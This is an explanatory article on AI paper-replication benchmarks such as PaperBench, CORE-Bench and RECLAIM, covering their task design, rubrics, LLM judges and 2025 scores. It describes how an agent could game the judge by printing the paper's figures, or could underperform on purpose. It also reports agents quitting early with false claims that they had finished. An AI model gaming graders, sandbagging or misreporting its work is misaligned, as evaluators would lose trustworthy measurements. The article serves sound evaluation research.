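# Published conference papers as a source of AI research replication tasks

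## What is a paper replication task, and why build tests from conference papers?

A paper replication task is a test in which an AI system has to reproduce results from a published research paper, either by rebuilding the experiments or rerunning the authors' own. Researchers collect such tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a common scoring rule, to find out how much machine learning research AI systems can do without help. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI systems rebuild 20 papers without the authors' code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) supplied the code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 100 papers and supplied whatever each paper's authors had released.

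Starace and colleagues built their benchmark at OpenAI and propose it as a measure in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because AI systems that can replicate papers on their own could speed up AI progress. How well published papers can serve that purpose depends partly on how they are produced.

### From experiment to accepted paper

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and compares it experimentally with older methods on standard datasets. Researchers submit the paper, which is a few pages long and usually has an appendix, to a conference. Conferences in machine learning serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other sciences, and NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest.

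Reviewers, mostly fellow researchers, read the manuscript without the authors' names on it and score it. An area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026), a chair recounts recommending only one of 16 papers for acceptance. ICML (2026) accepted a larger share overall, 6,552 of 24,661 submissions. NeurIPS (2025) enlisted 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes separate tracks for ordinary papers, datasets and benchmarks, and position papers, each with its own selection criteria.

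Authors present most accepted papers as posters, standing beside a printed summary. A small share become spotlights, a mark of distinction, or orals, which come with a talk. The forum user root (2025) reposted figures for NeurIPS 2025 showing 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals. The forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025) lists 144 orals and 191 spotlights among the 2,610 papers accepted to ICML 2024, the conference from which Starace and colleagues took their papers.

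Authors largely decide what to make public besides the paper. They may release their code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model has learned in training), only some of these, or none. These released artifacts matter a great deal to anyone trying to reproduce the results.

### Rerunning and rebuilding

Agents attempt these tasks. An agent is a language model that runs commands, writes code and acts over many steps towards a goal. The model itself only produces text, so a program called the scaffold gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. Scores therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold. Salunkhe and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for all models, because an elaborate one would favour the models its builders had tuned it for.

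Starace and colleagues found that a human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate one paper, so they used a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade instead. Salunkhe and colleagues did the same.

An agent's task depends mainly on whether it has the authors' code. Computational reproducibility means getting a paper's reported results by running the authors' code on their data. The difficulties are mostly software problems, such as missing version numbers, incompatible libraries, or a different kind of processor. Replication from scratch means rebuilding the method and experiments without that code, so the agent has to understand the paper well enough to write the program.

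Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Siegel and colleagues use "reproduce" for rerunning supplied code. Starace and colleagues use "replicate" for rebuilding, but they also use "reproduce" for a step within it. They count a result as replicated only once the agent's finished code has reproduced it on a fresh machine. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes their benchmark as testing whether agents can "reproduce AI research from scratch". Salunkhe and colleagues write "reproduce" whether or not the agent has any code. Descriptions of the same evidence also conflict. Siegel and colleagues list Raff's 255 attempted replications in a table of studies "with data and code available", while Salunkhe and colleagues describe them as attempts made without the authors' code. It is safest to ignore the verb and check what the agent was given.

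### Three choices, applied to one paper

Anyone who turns a paper into a task has to decide what the agent receives, what it must produce and how to check the result. One of the papers in RECLAIM shows how much each decision matters.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SharpZO*, present a way of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new classification jobs. The usual way of adapting such a model relies on backpropagation, which works out how each adjustable number affects the error but needs more memory than small devices have. SharpZO needs only forward passes, meaning that it runs the model and looks at the output. It tunes a small set of numbers, $w$, that alters the text prompt, and it does so in two stages. An evolutionary search tries out batches of candidates and moves towards the better ones. Then a finer search estimates the slope of the error $L$ by nudging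 $w$ a small distance $\mu$ forwards and backwards along a random direction $u$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(w + \mu u) - L(w - \mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

Each step moves $w$ against this estimate. SharpZO also nudges only the more important parts of $w$, which makes the estimate less noisy.

One test dataset, EuroSAT, contains satellite images in ten classes. Without tuning, ViT-B/16, the larger of the paper's two main versions of CLIP, classifies 47.60% of the EuroSAT test images correctly. Tuning it with ZIP, the best rival method, raises accuracy to 74.19%, and tuning it with SharpZO raises accuracy to 79.42%. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the SharpZO figure as the paper's match target, the single reported result that an agent must reproduce within a stated tolerance.

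**What the agent receives.** Yang and colleagues released their code, and both EuroSAT and CLIP are free to download. An agent given all three still has to install the software, find the right settings and run the tuning, because the only weights it receives are CLIP's. Without the code, it would have to write both search stages, the rule for switching off parts of $w$, and the rule for moving from one stage to the other once validation accuracy has gone ten steps without beating its best by more than 0.01. In the easiest version of CORE-Bench, by contrast, the agent receives the output of a finished run and only has to find the answer in it.

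A replication task also includes some information about the goal, and the amount varies. Salunkhe and colleagues tell the agent the dataset and the target figure, 79.42%, but withhold the configuration, so the agent has to work out from the paper which experiment produced that figure. In PaperBench, the agent has to infer from the paper which results count.

Computing time is also estimated from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the SharpZO experiment takes 0.07 H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. They derived this from the 12.7 minutes that Yang and colleagues report for EuroSAT on an older chip. The estimate is probably too low, because SharpZO took 12.7 minutes only to reach an accuracy that the rival methods could also reach, which must be below 79.42%. Any underestimate matters little, since the agent is allowed 8 H100-hours.

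**What the agent must produce.** If the task required only a number, the agent could copy 79.42 out of the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore require a report together with the logs and output files behind it. Starace and colleagues require a code repository with a script that regenerates the results, and they run the script themselves on a clean machine, which exposes any figure that the agent merely typed in. The RECLAIM task covers only one cell of one table, whereas Starace and colleagues require the agent to replicate a paper's experiments generally. For SharpZO, which is not among their papers, that would mean experiments on 11 datasets and several versions of CLIP, tests on altered images, and comparisons with parts of the method removed.

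**How to check the result.** When a paper states no margin, Salunkhe and colleagues allow a relative error of 5% in either direction. For SharpZO's 79.42% on EuroSAT, the accepted range is about 75.4% to 83.4%. ZIP's 74.19% falls just outside it, so the range separates SharpZO from its closest competing method. But Yang and colleagues also ran SharpZO with ResNet-50, a different version of CLIP, and got 80.77% on EuroSAT. An agent that tuned the wrong model could therefore score within the range, which is why the judge in RECLAIM has to trace each number back to the experiment that produced it.

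Siegel and colleagues instead compare the agent's answer with the output a person gets by running the paper's code, and they say they are not testing whether the paper's figures are right. If the SharpZO code gave 70%, then 70% would be the correct answer. PaperBench's judge grades against a rubric, a tree of separate requirements, and gives credit for each one the agent meets. An agent that wrote the evolutionary search correctly and got the rest wrong would earn some credit in PaperBench, but in RECLAIM it would not have reproduced the paper.

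### Why builders turn to papers

According to Siegel and colleagues, the basic problem in making such a benchmark is that the tasks should be realistically hard, yet much easier to build than to solve. A paper makes them much easier to build because its authors have already designed the experiment, described the method and reported the results to check a replication against.

In MLE-bench, by contrast, agents enter past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. They may use any method, and a higher score is better. This is a reasonable test of engineering, but as Salunkhe and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether an agent can carry out a prescribed method and arrive at a known number. Researchers have to do this all the time, because they need to compare new methods with older ones. For example, Yang and colleagues reran ZIP because the original experiments had capped the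 number of queries the method could make. They measured 74.19% accuracy on EuroSAT, compared with the published 64.60%.

Reviewers have also judged these papers worth publishing, so the benchmark builder doesn't have to invent problems and argue that they resemble research. Peer review is weaker evidence that the reported numbers can be reproduced. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers from leading venues, and only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data were completely reproducible. So an agent that fails to match a published number may not have made a mistake.

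Conference papers are also public, so outsiders can inspect a task and dispute it. But AI developers can train their models on the same papers and code. A model that has seen a task's solution in training may recall it instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. The yearly supply of new papers is a partial remedy. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, sets a submission deadline of January 22 for a conference that opens on July 31, and thousands of new papers should follow. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can rebuild it from each new set of papers.

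The more ambitious argument for these tests is that reproducing old research is a necessary step towards doing new research, as Siegel and colleagues put it. This seems right, since an agent that can't get a known result by a known method is unlikely to manage original work. But a successful replication is much weaker evidence that an agent can do original work, because the agent never had to decide what was worth trying.

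### From work done to work tested

Readers may compare these tasks with frontier AI development, the work leading AI companies do to train and improve their largest models. It includes assembling training data, planning and running training on thousands of processors, shaping the trained model's behaviour, measuring what the model can do, and a lot of software engineering to keep the processors in use. Some of this work resembles conference research, and the same people sometimes do both. For example, three of the six SharpZO authors were at Amazon. Companies publish part of what they learn and keep much of the rest private. Agents already do some of the work. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments, while the researchers judge which results to trust.

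AI research becomes a replication task of this kind only if it is written up, accepted at a conference and then chosen for the benchmark. Nobody knows how many experiments are never written up, but the later stages can be counted. ICML 2024 received 9,473 submissions and accepted 2,610. Starace and colleagues considered the 335 spotlights and orals among the accepted papers and kept 20.

A steep fall doesn't by itself make the final set unrepresentative. Salunkhe and colleagues drew 1,000 papers at random from a pool of 3,414, which made the pool smaller without favouring any kind of paper. They also excluded every experiment that needed more than 96 H100-hours, and that changed the mix. Only the second of these steps is a filter, meaning a step that makes some kinds of work more likely than others to become a task. For work of a given kind, the chance of ending up in a benchmark is a product:

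$$P(\text{task}) = P(\text{written up}) \times P(\text{accepted if written up}) \times P(\text{chosen if accepted})$$

Mild filters can therefore combine into a strong one. If one kind of work is half as likely as another to pass each of the three steps, it reaches the benchmark an eighth as often. Readers can correct for some of this by reweighting the scores. Salunkhe and colleagues, for instance, gave 33 of their 100 places to papers whose method the agent must rebuild without released code, although such papers make up only 13% of the 687 in their wider verified sample. They publish these proportions so that others can reweight the scores. But reweighting requires at least a few examples of each kind of work, and the benchmark will have none from any part of a company's work that is never written up.

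## How does PaperBench test replication from scratch?

PaperBench's tasks are long because it withholds the papers' original code. Starace and colleagues estimate that replicating each of the 20 papers would take a human expert at least several days. They expected most attempts to fall well short, so they designed the scoring to give partial credit. A score's meaning depends mostly on how that credit is added up.

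### From a paper to a finished run

The 20 papers from ICML 2024 fall under 12 of the conference's topics. Four are about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Others cover language models, image generators, or neural networks that solve physics equations. One of the 20, *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, presents a way to adapt a model without backpropagation, as SharpZO does.

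In the 2025 experiments, each agent started on a Linux system with a single A10 graphics processor. It had the paper, an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors, and a file of instructions. It could run shell commands and Python code, page through long files, and browse the web except for a list of blocked sites. Starace and colleagues also gave it a login for Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, in case a paper's experiments needed them. They stopped each run after 12 hours for practical reasons. PaperBench itself sets no limit on time or computing power, so two scores are comparable only if the agents had similar amounts of both.

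The agent's code repository must contain a script called `reproduce.sh`, which should run all the experiments and produce the results. The agent never sees the rubric.

After the attempt, the testers copy the repository to a new machine, also with an A10, and run its `reproduce.sh` script there. The script's log and output files become part of the submission. If the script crashes before producing a result, the agent earns no credit for that result, even if it got the right number during its own session. If there is no `reproduce.sh`, the agent can earn credit only for its code.

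The rerun could last up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. The experiments in a typical ICML paper are unlikely to fit into 5.5 minutes, so most of these scripts probably ran only a small part of them or crashed.

### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric begins with one broad requirement, for instance that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This is divided into the separate contributions, and each of those into finer requirements. The builders kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only the requirements that aren't divided further, called leaves, and each one either passes or fails.

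Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked it and cleared up ambiguities. This took many tens of hours per paper and was the slowest part of building PaperBench. Starace and colleagues tried having language models write rubrics instead, but found the results unreliable. The finished rubrics range from 69 leaves to 1,963 for a paper on physics-solving networks.

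Every requirement also has a weight. The engineers set the weights by hand, according to how important a requirement is compared with the others under the same parent. Difficulty does not affect the weight. If child $i$ has weight $w_i$ and score $s_i$, the parent's score is the weighted average:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose that a rubric has two main branches, and that the leaves within each branch have equal weight. The first branch has weight 2, and the agent passes half of its leaves. The second has weight 3, and the agent passes a quarter. The score for the paper is then

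$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.25}{2 + 3} = 0.35$$

or 35%. The number of leaves doesn't enter into it. If the first branch had two leaves and the second had 400, the agent would have passed 101 of 402 leaves, which is about 25%, and its score would still be 35%.

The overall PaperBench score is the unweighted average of the scores for the 20 papers. A paper whose rubric has 69 leaves therefore counts as much as one with 1,963, so a typical leaf in the smaller rubric affects the overall score far more than one in the larger rubric.

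A score of 100% would mean the agent met every requirement. The original authors' own code would probably score lower, since Starace and colleagues often found such code incomplete or buggy. They also accept that many other rubrics for the same paper would be just as valid. So a score of 35% partly reflects what one author and a few engineers considered important.

### Most requirements do not check a result

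There are three types of leaf. The rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?*, a paper on predicting which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update, has leaves of all three:

- A code development leaf asks whether the source code contains a correct implementation of something. One of them requires code that runs a particular language model on a set of test questions and checks its answers for exact matches.
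- An execution leaf asks whether the script actually carried out a step. One requires it to have tested a simplified version of the paper's forecasting method on every combination of model and dataset in one of the paper's tables, and to have recorded the scores.
- A result match leaf asks whether the output agrees with the paper. One requires the recorded scores to show that this simplification makes the forecasts worse on average in every setup.

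An agent could satisfy the last example with scores some way from the published ones, as long as the simplified method did worse. In RECLAIM, by contrast, an agent has to get within a few percent of one reported figure.

The three leaf types are a compromise between two problems. Matching the results is replication by definition, but with result leaves alone, nearly every attempt would have scored close to zero, and the benchmark would not have distinguished a good attempt from a hopeless one. Grading only the code would have been unreliable. Fully correct code would give the right results when run, but nobody can reliably tell whether a large program is correct just by reading it.

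Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 check code, 4,076 check execution, and only 566 (about 7%) check a result. These totals are a poor guide to the score because the physics paper, just one of 20, contributes 1,815 of the execution leaves, nearly half. The share of result leaves averages 14% across papers, ranging from 1% in the physics paper to 41% in a paper on adapting image generators. The weights also change how much each type of leaf counts toward the score.

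### How far to trust the judge

The judge in the main experiments was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. It grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the addendum, the requirement, some neighbouring requirements and the agent's files. If the files are too long to fit in its context window, it first ranks them by relevance and receives only the top ten. It then describes what a correct solution should look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a pass or a fail. It is instructed to be strict and to treat anything missing as a failure.

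Grading one attempt this way cost about $66. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert grader would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

PaperBench uses a separate test called JudgeEval to measure how well o3-mini's verdicts agree with those of experts. JudgeEval contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. Some replications started from the authors' code and others from scratch. Human experts graded every leaf, and PaperBench measures the judge's agreement with them by F1, which falls both when the judge passes leaves that the experts failed and when it fails leaves that they passed. o3-mini scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost more than twelve times as much.

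The judge's F1 score was 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and only 0.72 on code leaves. The low score on code leaves matters because the agents of 2025 earned nearly all their credit there. F1 also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes cancel out. If the judge wrongly passes leaves about as often as it wrongly fails them, a paper's total will be roughly right, but if it makes one kind of mistake more often, every total will be off in the same direction.

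To test a cheaper way of grading, Starace and colleagues had o3-mini grade one submission with more or less of the rubric merged together. The submission scored 93% when the whole rubric was merged into a single requirement, 48% with nine requirements, 30% with 30, and 25% with the full 361. This is only one submission, but the drop is so large that the detail in the rubrics seems to be much of what keeps the judge from scoring too high. Using a coarser rubric to save money could therefore inflate scores a great deal.

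An agent could also cheat deliberately. Typing figures into a results file wouldn't work, because the judge considers only data files that the clean rerun created or changed. A program that prints the paper's own figures when it runs would be harder to catch, because the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result leaf. The judge does see the source when it grades code and execution, so the agent would still lose that credit and might not gain much overall. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in rubrics this large, and they note that an agent could also do badly on purpose. JudgeEval can't settle either question because its submissions weren't designed to fool a judge, so Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges on submissions that are.

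### The scores of 2025

Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each paper. These models are old now, and the results are mainly useful for showing what affects scores on the test. With a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2%, and o3-mini, which was also the judge, 2.6%.

Much of this happened because agents gave up. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently ended its run early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. In early trials, some models had described a plan without carrying it out, some hadn't read the whole paper, and o1 had tended to attempt the entire job in one very long message. The benchmark's builders had already rewritten the instructions and renamed the tool for submitting work "end task" to discourage agents from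 using it too early. Most models still used it too early, and usually justified this by claiming that the instructions had asked for only a partial replication.

To keep models from stopping early, Starace and colleagues built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to end a run early and prompts the model at each turn to take only the next step. The overall score of o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and that of o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which put it well behind o1. Starace and colleagues think that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed only the early exit from BasicAgent, the first scaffold, but they didn't test this.

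The table gives each agent's overall score and its score on each type of leaf, in percent. The human row covers only three papers, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Model and scaffold | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
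| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Best human attempts | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

On PaperBench, o1 scored 24.4% without matching any of the papers' results. Its score came almost entirely from writing code that the judge considered correct, though it ran very little of that code successfully.

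These figures also suggest that the code leaves carry somewhat more than half of the total weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall by earning 35.4% of the credit for code and almost nothing for anything else. The scores for o1 with IterativeAgent give a similar estimate. An agent that wrote every program correctly but never ran any of them could therefore score around 50%.

Scores also vary a lot between runs. On one paper about how training makes language models less toxic, o1 with BasicAgent scored 0%, 13% and 23% in its three attempts. Averaging over 60 runs removes most of this variation, but a single run on a single paper means very little. Starace and colleagues advise other researchers to do repeated runs too.

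### Human experts and the first hour

For comparison, Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, after checking their CVs and giving them a technical test. They worked on four of the papers, with three people attempting each one independently. They chose papers they felt confident about. They had the same materials as the agents, including the addendum, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

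One of the four attempts stopped at 24 hours, which left three papers for the full comparison. On those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

This comparison favors the humans more than it appears to, because their figure comes from the best of three attempts, while the builders' chart of o1's progress shows the average of three runs. However, the human score understates how much further the experts got on execution and results. They met 20.4% of the execution requirements and 8.9% of the result requirements, while the agents had met hardly any of either. Still, 8.9% is low for trained researchers with 48 hours and the authors' clarifications, so replicating a paper from scratch is very hard for people too, at least within that time.

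To compare o1's progress over time with the humans', Starace and colleagues gave o1 36 hours with IterativeAgent and graded its work at intervals. o1 was ahead at first but made most of its progress in about the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. Across all 20 papers, extending o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

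Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve its work. They saw the same weakness in the other agents, none of which planned how to use the limited time. They may well be right, but the scaffold could have contributed. It repeatedly prompted o1 to take just the next step, which seems unlikely to encourage planning. The builders based it on BasicAgent, which also discards old messages when the record of a run grows too long for the model to handle. An agent that has lost its early notes will have more trouble improving its early work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduces a model trained to get around this limit by compaction, which lets it work on one task over millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

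The human comparison has also made the headline result confusing. In the plain-language summary on the ICML website, Starace and colleagues give 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts, which are evidently the three-paper figures. Both the ICML abstract and the preprint give 21.0%, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over all 20 papers with BasicAgent. On the same full test, o1 averaged higher, at 26.0%, with 36 hours and the other scaffold.

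### The version that only grades code

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by o1 at replicating a paper cost $400, so a single pass through the 20 papers cost $8,000, plus $66 per paper for grading. They therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. The agent still writes its code, but nobody reruns it, and the judge grades only the code development leaves. This version doesn't require a graphics processor, and grading costs about $10 per paper. They also expected that runs could be half as long, because the agent doesn't have to wait for experiments.

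With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, compared with 24.4% on the full test. The Code-Dev score is higher because Code-Dev leaves out the requirements that agents nearly always fail. The code itself was no better, since o1 had already earned 43.3% of the credit for code in the full test.

One might hope to predict the full score from the cheap one. For o1, the builders fitted the line

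$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{Code-Dev score} + 0.05$$

which turns 43.4% into about 24.5%, very close to the real average. But the correlation behind the line is only $r = 0.48$. Squaring this gives 0.23, so differences in the Code-Dev score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. That is surprisingly little, considering that o1 got nearly all its credit in the full test from code. Some of the mismatch is probably noise between runs, and papers also differ in how much weight their code carries. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough first indication, which seems about right. It is even less use for finding out whether an agent can get experiments to work, because it never runs them.

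Other researchers have cut the test down further. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* uses a "lite" selection of the Code-Dev papers and keeps o3-mini as the judge, but gives agents only one hour, on the grounds that neither BasicAgent nor IterativeAgent gained much after that. The one-hour limit is a sensible saving for the models of early 2025, but it would hide later gains by a model that keeps improving its work for longer.

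### Scores in later system cards

Most of the later PaperBench results come from OpenAI's system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. For its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI used only the ten of the 20 papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of external data. It gave the model one attempt at high reasoning effort, without web browsing. Under these conditions, the "thinking" version of GPT-5 scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model.

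OpenAI again used ten papers to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and that model got the highest score so far. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one percentage point lower. A week later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version built for programming, beat both models. OpenAI ran it at "Extra High" effort, one step above the setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so some of its lead over that model may come from the extra reasoning.

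In both December cards, OpenAI used PaperBench as one of four tests of whether a model could do the work of a capable mid-career research engineer, and concluded that neither model could.

These results show that scores rose from one OpenAI model to the next, more or less. They can't be set beside the 21.0% or the 24.4% from the original experiments, because too much about the test is different:

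| Source | Papers | Judge | Scaffold | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, full test | 20 | o3-mini | BasicAgent or IterativeAgent | Yes, with blocked sites |
| *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | "Lite" selection, code only | o3-mini | BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, one hour | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
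| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The missing details could change the score. Changing the scaffold nearly doubled o1's score in the original experiments, and a different judge could be more or less generous. The choice of papers can have just as large an effect. With IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 9.8% on its worst paper and 46.6% on its best. Its average was 16.1% across its ten worst papers and 32.8% across its ten best. Selecting papers by data size is unlikely to produce either extreme, but it could easily move a score by several points without any change in the model. The human baseline covers only four papers, so an average well above 41.4% over ten papers wouldn't show that the agent had overtaken the experts.

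## What do tests that hand over the authors' code measure?

PaperBench's agents earned nearly all their credit for writing code and very little for running it. CORE-Bench tests almost nothing but running code, because Siegel and colleagues give the agent the authors' own working code. In 2024 their best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. By the end of 2025 the builders considered the benchmark solved, and they then reviewed the tasks to find out what the scores had measured.

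### Ninety papers from CodeOcean

Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers store a study's code and data, along with the software needed to run them, in a bundle called a capsule. They collected all 5,090 capsules on the site and applied ten criteria. The code had to be in Python or R, come with a README file (the authors' notes on how to use it), start with a fairly simple command, and finish in under 45 minutes. The results had to be clearly labeled and stay much the same from one run to the next. One rejected capsule gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

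The final set has 90 papers, half for developing agents and half for testing them. Each paper was made into three tasks of different difficulty, for a total of 270. Most published scores are for the hardest tasks from the 45 test papers, so each task is worth about 2.2 percentage points.

Siegel and colleagues classify 37 of CORE-Bench's 90 papers as computer science, 28 as social science and 25 as medicine. Papers from machine learning conferences can therefore hardly make up more than 41% of the benchmark, and the real share is probably a good deal lower, since computer science covers much besides machine learning. The builders wanted similar numbers from each discipline, so computer science has a smaller share than on CodeOcean, where it accounts for about 76% of the Python and R capsules in these three disciplines.

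### How much help the agent gets

At the easy level, the agent only has to find the answers in the output of a finished run. At the medium level, it must produce that output itself, but it receives a Dockerfile, which a program called Docker uses to install the right software automatically. At the hard level, called CORE-Bench Hard, the agent has only the code, the data and the README. It must install the software, work out which command to run, run it, and find the answers.

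Each paper has between one and eight questions, which are the same at every level. Some ask for a number, such as a model's accuracy on test data, and others ask about a figure, such as the label on an axis. Every task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing, and the agent must answer all of the task's questions correctly to earn any credit.

To establish the correct answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each capsule three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one more run should fall 95% of the time. If $n$ runs have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval is

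$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With three runs, $t$ is 4.30, so the interval is generous, extending about $5s$ either side of the mean. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For any other numerical answer, $s$ is zero and the agent has to match the value exactly, which later caused trouble.

### Only papers that already reproduce

Siegel and colleagues tested agents only on papers whose code a person had already got to work. Checking whether one paper reproduces can take a few hours, so doing it for about a hundred papers from different fields would have been impractical, whereas CodeOcean's capsules usually run with little effort. They also weren't testing whether the published results are right, so they "did not see a need to include irreproducible papers".

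The rule makes failures easier to interpret, because an agent that fails with code a person has already run successfully has probably made a mistake. But Salunkhe and colleagues object that a benchmark containing only papers with working code gives no information about papers without it. They built RECLAIM to find out how much reproduction depends on what authors release, which never varies in CORE-Bench. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) similarly describes the use of CodeOcean as a selection bias towards projects that already reproduce.

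The objection seems right, though CORE-Bench is still a fair way to compare how well two agents get code to run. It is a poor way to estimate how often an agent would reproduce a paper picked at random. Siegel and colleagues themselves cite work in finance in which 484 of 1,008 results failed to reproduce even with code and data available. CORE-Bench also can't test whether an agent recognises that a paper doesn't reproduce, which is much of the point of checking papers. A wrong answer and an honest report of failure both score zero, so always claiming success never lowers an agent's score.

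### From 21% to "solved"

Siegel and colleagues started with AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, it solved 6.7% of the hard tasks. They then spent a few days adding hints about mistakes they had seen, plus an automatic check on the format of the answer file. The improved scaffold, CORE-Agent, solved 60.0% of the easy tasks, 57.8% of the medium ones and 21.5% of the hard ones.

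The small drop from easy to medium suggests that the agent could run a command when told which one. Installing the software was much harder. Agents got stuck on conflicts between library versions and repeatedly tried to install the same library. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task helped only a little, increasing the hard score on the development papers from 26% to 31%. The agent also had trouble reading the output. Even at the easy level, it answered 88% of the written questions correctly but only 59% of those about images.

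Scores rose fairly slowly through most of 2025. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public leaderboard for the hardest level, shows 37.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 (August). Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored only 42.2% with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then sent the benchmark's builders his results for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, which showed a score of 77.8%.

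Carlini had also noticed errors in the grading. The builders checked and found eight tasks on which Opus 4.5 had given a good answer that the automatic grader could reject. In some, the three manual runs had given identical results, so the prediction interval had no width and the grader penalised tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had ambiguous questions, and the agent had chosen a reasonable reading that the builders hadn't anticipated. The builders also removed a ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works.

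These corrections raised the score from 35 of 45 tasks to 42 of 44, or 95%. (Regrading eight tasks raised the count by only seven, presumably because the original grader had already accepted either one of the eight or the task that was removed.) Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's builders, announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the project's *Insights* page dates to December 3, 2025.

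The scores to compare are 42% for CORE-Agent and 78% for Claude Code, because both come from the uncorrected grader. Claude Code's 95% came after the builders checked its answers by hand, which they did not do for CORE-Agent. Kapoor notes that the grader's errors were hard to see when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, because few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

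### What a closer look at the tasks turned up

Benchmark builders usually replace a benchmark with a harder one once the best agents score near 100%. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that this throws away useful information, and they used CORE-Bench Hard to show what else one can learn from a saturated benchmark. They had language models search the best agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read every failed or flagged run themselves.

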